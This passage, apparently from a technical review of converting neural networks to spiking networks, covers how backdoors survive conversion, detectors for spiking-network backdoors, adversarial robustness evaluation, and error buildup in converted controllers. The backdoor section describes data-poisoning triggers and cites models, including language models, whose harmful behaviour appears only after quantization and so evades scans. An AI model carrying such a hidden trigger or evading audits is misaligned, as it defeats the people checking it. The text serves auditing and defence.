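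Keeping potentials between inputs makes the network path dependent again, and more strongly, even with fixed weights. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately keep them because their sensor data form one continuous series, and some converted controllers also carry potential from one decision to the next. In the wheel example at T = 4, the probe result was −0.05. If an earlier image had left a potential of 0.3 in the first neuron, that neuron would spike three times instead of twice, and the probe result for the same image would be 0.45. The network would need 15 timesteps instead of ten to guarantee the right answer for any starting potentials between zero and the threshold.

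## Backdoors and resistance to adversarial inputs after conversion

A backdoor makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. An adversarial input is an input altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly, and it can work on a network that nobody has tampered with.

### Converting a network that has a backdoor

Jin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning-based Backdoor Attack Framework against Supervised Learning Rules*, planted backdoors in conventional image classifiers and then converted them to spiking networks. They used the VGG11 and ResNet18 architectures and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. The trigger was a patch in the corner of the image, 2 by 2 pixels for MNIST and 3 by 3 for CIFAR-10. They added it to 10% of the training images by default and relabelled those images as the target class. The converted networks ran for 400 timesteps.

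Jin and colleagues compared three rules for setting thresholds. MaxNorm uses the largest activation in each layer, and RobustNorm uses a high percentile of the activations. Spike-Norm uses the largest weighted input that a layer receives once the earlier layers are spiking. In most cases, the converted networks assigned close to 100% of triggered images to the target class.

The migration rate is the attack's success rate on the converted network divided by its success rate on the source network. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, for source networks with different shares of poisoned training images.

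| Images poisoned | Source network | Converted with MaxNorm | Converted with Spike-Norm, scaling factor 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.09 | 95.72 | 60.67 |
| 4% | 96.95 | 96.74 | 81.66 |
| 8% | 98.05 | 97.84 | 92.46 |
| 12% | 98.43 | 98.10 | 97.46 |
| 16% | 98.72 | 98.22 | 93.32 |
| 20% | 98.64 | 98.51 | 96.41 |

The migration rate was above 99% at every level of poisoning with MaxNorm, but ranged from 63% to 99.9% with Spike-Norm. Both converted networks in the first row come from the same source network, so the conversion rule alone changed the success rate by 35 percentage points.

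Backdoors probably survive conversion so well because training on the trigger makes the target class score far above the others, so even a large conversion error can leave the prediction unchanged. This would also explain why backdoors survived in converted networks that classified clean images poorly. Jin and colleagues tested ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using each of the ten classes as the target. The converted networks classified only 59% to 69% of clean images correctly, but the attack succeeded on 90% to 98% of triggered ones. A loss of accuracy after conversion therefore doesn't show that a backdoor is gone.

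A scan at 16 timesteps could also give a different result from one at 400. For VGG11, both accuracy and attack success fluctuated severely during the first 100 timesteps before settling, though ResNet18 showed no such fluctuation.

In the conversion experiments, Jin and colleagues set the thresholds with the poisoned dataset, so triggered images influenced the thresholds. They report that using clean data instead reduced the average migration rate from 92.21% to 23.6%. However, the 92.21% comes from plain conversion with Spike-Norm, while the 23.6% comes from a hybrid method that also retrains the converted network on clean data. The retraining could account for the whole reduction. Elsewhere, they report success rates above 85% for the same hybrid method with clean data, so even the benefit of retraining is uncertain.

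### Why a clean scan is harder to carry over

An auditor who knows the trigger can use a few hundred test images to check whether it still works after conversion. If a scan finds no trigger, the auditor has no known trigger to test, and conversion adds thresholds, initial potentials and rounding that the scan of the source weights did not cover. If the scan rejected a possible trigger because the target class scored just below the top class, a small conversion error could give the target class the highest score.

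Quantization, the closest relative of spiking conversion, raises a more serious concern. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) describe models whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, so scans at full precision do not detect it. They tested conventional image classifiers and language models. In Jin and colleagues' conversion experiments, the backdoors were already active in the source network. Neither paper demonstrates a backdoor that becomes active only after spiking conversion.

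An auditor can't rule out a backdoor in the converted network by scanning only the source network, unless both networks give exactly the same outputs for every input and the scan relied only on outputs. Otherwise, the auditor has to scan the converted network with its final thresholds, timesteps and number precision.

### Detecting backdoors in a spiking network

Many existing backdoor detectors work poorly on spiking networks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, tested four of them on networks that classify event-camera data. They used three datasets and three kinds of trigger: one that stayed in place, one that moved, and one that a program generated separately for each input. They had ten backdoored networks for each combination of dataset and trigger, 90 in total, plus 30 clean networks.

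They also built TMPBD, a backdoor detector for spiking networks that needs no data. For each class, it starts with random inputs and adjusts them to make the time-averaged membrane potential of that class's output neurons exceed that of every other class by as much as possible. A backdoor tends to make this gap unusually large for the target class.

TMPBD then tests whether the largest gap is an outlier. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve, to the gaps of the other classes. If H is the probability that a value from this distribution is below the largest gap, and K is the number of classes, then

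p = 1 − H^K

The detector reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, it reports one at H = 0.999, where p = 0.01, but not at H = 0.99, where p = 0.10.

| Detector | What it looks for | Backdoored networks flagged, of 90 | Target class identified, of 90 | Clean networks flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small trigger for each class | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| ABS | Suspicious neurons, then a trigger that activates them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
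| Neuron simulation | Suspicious neurons only | 48 | 3 | 8 |
| MMBD | An unusually large gap in firing rates | 26 | 8 | 2 |
| TMPBD | An unusually large gap in membrane potentials | 88 | 86 | 4 |

Neural Cleanse flagged more than half of the backdoored networks, but it also flagged two thirds of the clean ones and almost never identified the right target class. Li and colleagues note that its results depended on the dataset and not on the attack.

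MMBD and TMPBD both look for an outlying gap between classes, but MMBD measures it in firing rates, which leave out any potential that has not produced a spike. This may be one reason for the failures. Li and colleagues found that, on clean inputs, the target class in a backdoored network had a raised membrane potential but a normal-looking firing rate. They suggest that Neural Cleanse and ABS fail for another reason. Both methods try to reconstruct the trigger, which in event-camera data can vary over time as well as in position, so there are far more possibilities to search.

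Some of these problems may be smaller in converted networks, which Li and colleagues did not test. A converted classifier usually receives an ordinary image, so the search space for a trigger is no larger than it was for the source network. In many conversions, the output neurons also add up their input without spiking, so the detector receives real-valued scores instead of firing rates. But reconstructing a trigger still requires gradients, which spiking neurons don't provide.

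For networks that fail the scan, Li and colleagues propose limiting the inputs to neurons in the early layers and tuning the limits on a small set of clean, unlabelled data. This reduced the success rate of the input-specific trigger from 100% to 8.44% on average. Applying the limits only to inputs that the network assigned to the suspected target class reduced the rate to 2.81%.

### Adversarial training before conversion

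The most common defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such inputs during training and trains the network to classify them correctly. Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly when an attacker can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount.

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, adversarially train the source network and then convert it. They copy the weights, set each layer's threshold from the inputs it receives, and run the converted network for eight timesteps. They then train its weights and thresholds further on adversarial inputs. This fine-tuning is part of the conversion because they discard the source network's batch normalization averages and have to estimate new ones from the spikes.

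In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) extend the method to networks with most of their connections removed. They prune the source network after adversarial training, convert it, and fine-tune the remaining weights.

The table shows accuracy in percent on clean images and on images whose pixels an attacker could change by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. The last row comes from Schmolli and colleagues, and the others come from Özdenizci and Legenstein. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also rewards similar answers for clean and altered images.

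| Network and dataset | Training of source network | Source, clean | Source, attacked | Converted, clean | Converted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.10 | 0.09 | 93.53 | 0.74 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 93.55 | 21.15 | 92.14 | 13.18 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (TRADES) | 92.10 | 32.94 | 91.39 | 19.65 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 74.90 | 9.46 | 70.02 | 7.64 |
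| ResNet-20, SVHN | Adversarial | 96.50 | 29.56 | 91.90 | 21.51 |
| VGG-16 with 90% of weights removed, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (TRADES) | 92.3 | 22.2 | 89.5 | 26.1 |

The source and converted figures are not strictly comparable. The tests used one gradient-based attack on each source network but many versions of it on each converted network, where an image counted as misclassified if any version succeeded.

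Source networks with higher robust accuracy generally produced converted networks with higher robust accuracy. Schmolli and colleagues trained the source network against larger disturbances, which raised the pruned network's robust accuracy from 26.1% to 40.0%, although clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.2%.

Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much of this resistance the converted network inherited. On CIFAR-10, Özdenizci and Legenstein got a robust accuracy of 10.03% from an adversarially trained source network with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.74% from an ordinary source network with adversarial fine-tuning. The source weights therefore seem to have contributed most of the resistance in that case. On SVHN, however, an ordinary source network had a robust accuracy of 0.15%, and its converted version reached 10.35% after adversarial fine-tuning.

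All these converted networks received further training, so the experiments show that adversarial training helps, but they don't show how much resistance conversion alone would preserve.

### Why gradient-based tests can overstate robustness

Robust accuracy measured by attacking a network is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Certified robustness gives a lower limit. For spiking networks, the upper limit can be far too high, because the usual attacks follow gradients and the all-or-nothing output of a spiking neuron has no useful gradient.

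An attacker uses the gradient to find how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. In a spiking network, most small changes have no effect because they don't add or remove a spike. Neurons close to their threshold are the most sensitive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues identify them as the main factor limiting the robustness of directly trained spiking networks in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026). But the true gradient is zero except exactly at the threshold, so the attacker can't use it to choose how to change the pixels.

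Testers therefore replace the spiking neuron's jump with a smooth curve when they calculate the gradient. The slope of this curve is called a surrogate gradient. A common choice is

g(x) = α / (2 · (1 + (παx/2)²))

where x is the distance between the membrane potential and the threshold, and α sets how sharp the curve is. With α = 10, the slope is 5 at the threshold but only 0.08 at a distance of 0.5. With α = 2, it is 1 at the threshold and 0.29 at the same distance. The sharp curve is closer to the real jump, but its gradient almost vanishes for many neurons. The flatter curve keeps the gradient alive but describes the neuron less accurately. In either case the attack may fail even though an adversarial input exists.

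Özdenizci and Legenstein retested SNN-RAT, an earlier method that trains spiking networks directly with adversarial inputs. They reproduced its published robust accuracy of 21.16% on CIFAR-10 and 11.31% on CIFAR-100 when the attack used the same surrogate gradient as training. When they repeated the attack with different surrogate shapes and widths, and counted an image as misclassified if any version succeeded, robust accuracy fell to 13.47% and 7.76%. A stronger attack, which tried to push each image towards nine different classes in turn, reduced it to 7.69% and 4.72%.

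Schmolli and colleagues warn that using only the training surrogate can create "a false sense of security". They also tested an attack that other researchers had designed for spiking networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, one of their pruned networks had a robust accuracy of 15.7% under that attack but only 9.2% when they tried several surrogates.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the surrogate during the attack instead of trying a fixed set. They measure how far the gradient has vanished, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the area under the surrogate curve between −x and x, where x is the neuron's distance from its threshold. For each neuron, timestep and image, they keep a running average of this distance and make the curve sharper when the average is small. A neuron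 that is usually 0.1 from its threshold gets a curve roughly five times as sharp as one usually 0.5 away. This keeps the curve as accurate as possible while limiting how far the gradient vanishes on average.

Wang and colleagues combine this with an attack that adapts its step size. The attack succeeded substantially more often than existing attacks across several training methods, architectures and neuron types, including integrate-and-fire neurons. They conclude that the robustness of current spiking networks "has been significantly overestimated".

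Some of the apparent resistance may still be real. In *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025), SEW-ResNet networks with no added defence resisted attacks about as well as several published defences, but Spiking-ResNet networks did not. The paper attributes SEW-ResNet's resistance to how few input pixels have a nonzero gradient, which limits what an attacker can achieve. It also checks the size of the gradients to rule out a failure of the test, but those gradients depend on a surrogate too, so the check isn't conclusive.

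An auditor of a converted network can also take gradients from the source network, which computes nearly the same function without jumps. Özdenizci and Legenstein include an attack of this kind in their set, replacing the spiking neurons with ReLU units when they calculate the gradient. Another option is to create adversarial images on the source network and try them on the converted one. These transferred images are a useful cross-check but a weak test on their own, because in Özdenizci and Legenstein's experiments they succeeded less often than the combined gradient attacks.

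Gradient-free attacks don't need the surrogate. Schmolli and colleagues used Square Attack, which alters random squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a wrong answer. They ran it in the same way on the pruned source network from the table and on its converted version.

| Attempts allowed per image | Source network's robust accuracy | Converted network's robust accuracy |
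|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.1% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 46.5% |
| 5,000 | 32.7% | 36.3% |

The converted network did worse in the shorter tests but better in the longest, so comparing the networks at a single number of attempts could mislead the auditor. Its lead at 5,000 attempts might reflect the jumps in its response, because a random search progresses slowly when many changes leave the scores the same. The strongest gradient attack reduced the converted network's robust accuracy to 21.1%, so using Square Attack alone would have overstated its robustness.

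## Small errors in a controller that acts repeatedly

A controller's command changes the state of the physical process, and that new state is the controller's next input, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. After a few commands, the converted network may receive inputs that the source network would never have encountered. The single-step proofs of Gupta and colleagues show that each command stays within a safe range, but a long series of permitted commands can still steer a vehicle off the road.

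### How an error builds up

Suppose a controller keeps a vehicle near a target path, and the state is its distance from that path. Let d be the gap between the vehicle's position under the converted network and its position under the source network, with both starting from the same place. If every command from the converted network pushes the vehicle 0.02 too far in the same direction, then

next d = a·d + 0.02

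The vehicle and the controller together multiply any existing gap by the factor a between one decision and the next. The gap shrinks by a fifth if a is 0.8 and grows by a tenth if a is 1.1.

| Decisions | Gap with a = 0.8 | Gap with a = 1 | Gap with a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 23.3 |

In the stable case (a = 0.8), the gap never exceeds 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1, five times the error of a single command, but in the unstable case it grows without limit. The source network may still have passed every test in the unstable loop if the vehicle started on the path and nothing pushed it off.

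The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. If the errors alternate between +0.02 and −0.02, the gap in the stable case ends up alternating between about +0.011 and −0.011, a ninth the size of the gap from a constant error. With a = 1, the gap never exceeds 0.02.

### Where the error bound has to hold

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a definition of stability that extends the first case to processes with many state variables. A loop is stable in their sense if there are constants C and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that a disturbance to one command changes the state that follows j decisions later by at most Cρ^j times the size of the disturbance. The effects of several disturbances add up. If the source network's loop is stable and conversion changes no command by more than ε, the gap between the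 two runs is therefore at most

Cε / (1 − ρ)

With C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, this gives the limit of 0.1 from the table. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 1. An auditor could compare this limit with the distance between the source network's path and the system's physical limits. The bound ε has to hold at every state within that limiting distance of the source network's path, because the converted network may reach any of them.

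Simchowitz and colleagues show that a controller's error can grow exponentially in use when it is small only on the original path. They study imitation learning, in which a new controller learns from recordings of an expert. The recordings may contain little information about how to act in states the expert never visited. They prove that, for at least one process in a family of stable processes, any smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H over H decisions, until it reaches a fixed cap. Over 100 decisions, that is a factor of about 130.

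A converted network has the source network's weights, so it resembles the source network away from the recorded path too, which gives it an advantage over an imitator. But an auditor who compares the two networks only on states the source network visited learns nothing about the conversion error in other states.

### Converted controllers in simulated robots

In *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control*, Xu, Huang and colleagues measured this effect on four simulated bodies that have to run or hop forwards. They trained conventional networks with two hidden layers to control the bodies through commands of three to eight continuous numbers. They then converted the networks to integrate-and-fire neurons and reset every membrane potential before each decision. An episode lasted up to 1,000 decisions, and its total reward is called the return.

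Xu and colleagues calculated the expected return for four combinations of actions and states. In the second, they scored the actions that the converted network would choose in states the source network had reached.

| Body | T | Source actions, source states | Converted actions, source states | Source actions, converted states | Converted actions, converted states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8 | 6,505 | 6,217 | 4,052 | 3,988 |
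| HalfCheetah | 8 | 13,193 | 13,164 | 4,146 | 4,104 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 13,193 | 13,190 | 9,721 | 9,711 |
| Hopper | 8 | 3,594 | 3,605 | 3,519 | 3,532 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 4,582 | 4,621 | 3,119 | 3,123 |

For HalfCheetah at eight timesteps, replacing only the source network's actions with the converted network's reduced the return by 0.2%. When the converted network controlled the body, the return fell by 69%. Most of this loss came from the changed states, since the source network's actions would have earned hardly more in the states the converted network reached. For Ant, replacing only the actions reduced the return by 4.4%, but the changed states again accounted for most of the loss. For Hopper, the total loss was less than 2%.

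The action errors cause the changed states, so the comparison separates the immediate loss caused by a slightly wrong action from the loss caused by the states it leads to. A test on single inputs measures only the immediate loss. For HalfCheetah at 32 timesteps, that was 0.03%, while the full loss was 26%. The two networks' paths were close at the start of an episode and gradually moved apart.

### Errors that repeat

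Xu and colleagues then examined why later actions did not correct the earlier errors. They gave both networks the same state and took the difference between the two actions as the first error. Each action led to its own new state. At the next decision, they compared three actions: the source network's action at its own new state, and both networks' actions at the converted network's new state.

Each of their three measures is the cosine of the angle between the first error and a difference between two of these actions. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

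- **ANN Correction** uses the change in the source network's action caused by the changed state. A negative value means that the source network pushes back against the first error.
- **SNN Consistency** uses the new conversion error at the changed state. A positive value means that the converted network tends to repeat the first error.
- **SNN Drift** uses the whole difference between the two networks' next actions, which is the sum of the other two differences.

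The table gives the values at 16 timesteps, along with the loss of return calculated from the same paper's figures.

| Body | ANN Correction | SNN Consistency | SNN Drift | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −0.188 | 0.276 | 0.030 | 7.6% |
| HalfCheetah | −0.070 | 0.101 | 0.043 | 51% |
| Hopper | −0.256 | 0.481 | 0.129 | 0.6% |
| Walker2d | −0.185 | 0.462 | 0.180 | 24% |

For all four bodies, the source network corrected earlier errors, while the converted network repeated them. Xu and colleagues conclude that this repetition is the key mechanism behind the loss. Repetition alone can't explain the size of the loss, because Hopper had the strongest repetition and lost the least, while HalfCheetah had the weakest and lost the most. The cosines don't measure how large the errors are or how strongly each body amplifies them, which a represents in the earlier example.

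One would expect neurons that reset before every decision to repeat their errors, because successive states are usually similar and the neurons round them in the same way each time. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1, a starting potential of 0.5 and a constant input of 0.4 sends two spikes in four timesteps, so its output at every decision is 0.5, which is 0.1 too high.

### Carrying potential into the next decision

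The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose replaces the full reset with

starting potential = θ/2 + α × (last final potential − last starting potential)

The result is limited to between 0 and θ. The bracketed term is the residual potential that caused the neuron's last error, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to carry over. A neuron that sent no spikes does not carry over a negative residual, because the matching ReLU unit would have output zero for a negative input.

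With α = 0.5, the neuron in the example starts its second decision at 0.3 and sends one spike, so its output is 0.25. It starts the third at 0.8 and sends two. From then on its error alternates between 0.1 too high and 0.15 too low. The average error shrinks in size from 0.1 to 0.025, but every second command is now off by 0.15 instead of 0.1.

The remedy raised the average return across the four bodies from 64.7% to 72.3% of the source network's at eight timesteps, and from 89.7% to 93.5% at 32. These figures are for source networks trained with TD3, one of three learning algorithms tested. The gains were larger in six tasks where the controller received camera images, with the average rising from 40.8% to 74.2% at 32 timesteps and from 69.6% to 91.8% at 64. HalfCheetah's return at eight timesteps rose only from 4,104 to 4,625, which is about 35% of the source network's.

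An α that is too large overcorrects and lowers the return, so Xu and colleagues searched for a good value between 0 and 1. They don't mention choosing α on separate episodes from those they scored, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high. The search included α = 0, which switches the remedy off. For Ant at 16 timesteps, the scores with and without the remedy are identical, presumably because 0 was the best choice.

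Reducing the error of each decision also works. Neurons with several thresholds, combined with a code that transmits changes in value, reached 99.3% of the source network's return in four timesteps without carry-over. Adding carry-over raised this only to 99.8%. The more precise neurons have an advantage in an audit because the engineer can still reset them before every decision.

### What memory costs the auditor

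The source network has no memory, but with carry-over, the converted network's commands also depend on earlier observations, as in the wheel example. An equivalence proof that assumes one fixed starting potential for each neuron therefore does not apply to the deployed controller.

The auditor can repair the proof by treating every starting potential as an unknown between 0 and θ, which covers any history. For HalfCheetah, this adds 512 unknowns to the 17 inputs. It also loosens the bound. If a first-layer neuron's input stays between zero and the threshold, its error is at most θ/(2T) when it starts at θ/2, but can reach θ/T when it may start anywhere between 0 and θ. The remedy improves behaviour over a whole run but doubles this neuron's worst-case error at a single decision.

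The tester also has to run complete episodes, because feeding observations to the network in random order creates histories that would never occur in operation. To reproduce one bad command, an investigator needs either the stored potentials or every observation since the last full reset.

Memory doesn't guarantee good control either. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (Stewart, Leontie and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversion of a controller for Astrobee, a free-flying robot used on the International Space Station. The converted network ran on a Loihi 2 chip and steered a simulated robot. The network's neurons keep their state between decisions and send a message only when their value has changed by more than a threshold.

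On ten random manoeuvres, the average final position error was 0.060 metres with the source network and 0.402 metres with the converted one. On a simple half-metre move, the errors were 0.021 and 0.202 metres. The robot settled in the wrong place, much like the stable case in the first table, where a constant error leaves a fixed gap. Stewart and colleagues suspect that errors from the spike encoding and the low-precision numbers accumulated. The message threshold may also contribute, because a controller can't correct an offset too small to trigger a message.

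### Why game-playing networks lost less

Earlier conversions of networks that play Atari video games had more encouraging results. These networks, called deep Q-networks, estimate the value of each of up to 18 available actions and choose the one with the highest estimate. In *Strategy and Benchmark for Converting Deep Q-Networks to Event-Driven Spiking Neural Networks*, Tan, Patel and Kozma converted them for 17 games and ran the spiking versions for 500 timesteps per decision. Across 50 plays of each game, the converted networks' average scores were between 91.9% and 121.8% of the originals'.

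As with class labels, a small error in the values often leaves the chosen action unchanged, and the game then continues as it would have without the error. A continuous command, like a predicted coordinate, is almost always slightly wrong, so almost every decision disturbs the process. Simchowitz and colleagues cite earlier proofs that errors in discrete imitation grow at most polynomially with the number of decisions. Those proofs require the imitator to match the expert's choice almost every time.

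The converted Atari networks didn't meet that requirement. Tan and colleagues showed each frame to both networks while the converted one played, and counted how often they chose the same action. The networks agreed on only 66% of frames in Krull and 61% in Video Pinball, yet the converted network had the higher average score in both games. Tan and colleagues explain that the values of actions are often close, so a conversion error tends to replace the best action with one that is nearly as good. Adding the output neurons' residual potential to their firing rates can restore many of the original network's choices. In Crazy Climber, it raised agreement from 45.3% to 82.5%.

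Discrete actions did not prevent every failure. Setting the thresholds from the 99.99th percentile of activations instead of the 99.9th cut the average score from 74,012 to 8 in Video Pinball and from 54,692 to 30,580 in Star Gunner. The main results use the better setting for each game, which makes conversion look more reliable than it would be with one fixed rule. The Atari networks also ran for far more timesteps than the robot controllers, so the type of action is not the only reason their results differ.

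### A stability proof for linear systems

If a neuron never discards its residual potential, its total output can't keep falling further behind its total input. *Emulation-based Neuromorphic Control for the Stabilization of LTI Systems* (Petri, Scheres and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to prove that a spiking controller keeps a process stable.

They assume the process is linear, meaning its state changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of state variables and commands. They also assume that a conventional controller, whose command is a constant K times the measurement, would bring the process to rest. In the simplest case, two neurons replace this controller, one for positive measurements and one for negative ones. Each neuron adds up its input continuously. When its potential reaches a threshold Δ, the neuron sends an impulse of size α to the process and resets its potential to zero.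 The reset discards nothing, because in continuous time the potential is exactly Δ when the neuron fires. The engineer chooses α and Δ so that α/Δ = K.

The proof has three steps:

1. Up to any moment, the total command sent as impulses differs from the total of K times the measurement by at most α₁ + α₂, the sum of the two neurons' impulse sizes.
2. If the running total of a disturbance to a stable linear process never exceeds E, the disturbance shifts the state by at most γE. The constant γ depends on the process and on K.
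3. The state therefore always stays within γ(α₁ + α₂) of the path it would follow under the conventional controller.

Suppose the process has one state variable, each impulse shifts it by the impulse's size, and the conventional controller makes deviations decay at a rate of 1. Then γ is 2, and with impulses of size 0.05 the state stays within 0.2 of the conventional controller's path. The process ends up near its resting point but not necessarily at it. Petri and colleagues note that no better guarantee is possible if the process is unstable by itself, because nothing holds it in place between spikes.

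They tested the method on a model of a chemical reactor that has four state variables and is unstable without control. The three rows of the table use successively smaller impulses and thresholds.

| Spikes sent | Guaranteed limit on the deviation | Deviation in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 3.348 | 1.101 |
| 540 | 0.838 | 0.284 |
| 1,421 | 0.223 | 0.075 |

The guarantee is about three times the simulated deviation, and tightening it takes more spikes.

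This proof doesn't cover the robot controllers that Xu and colleagues converted. Those controllers normally reset every potential between decisions, which discards the remainder that the first step relies on. The neuron that was 0.1 too high at every decision would accumulate an error of 10 over 100 decisions. Partial carry-over slows this growth but doesn't stop it, because the alternating errors of +0.1 and −0.15 still add up to −2.5 over the same 100 decisions.

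Petri and colleagues' controller is a single layer that reads the measurements directly and reproduces a known constant. They also prove that a larger single layer can approximate any continuous piecewise linear function of one measurement. A converted controller has several layers, and the later ones receive spikes instead of measurements. Their stability proof requires a linear process, which a running robot is not, because its feet repeatedly strike the ground. They define the stability property for nonlinear processes too, but don't determine which ones have it. The proof also treats each spike as an instantaneous impulse. For spikes that last a short time, they bound a neuron's accumulated error at 2α but don't prove stability.

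The limit Cε/(1 − ρ) applies without such restrictions on the network or the process. But to use it, the auditor has to prove that the source network keeps the process stable, and they can't do this by examining only the network.
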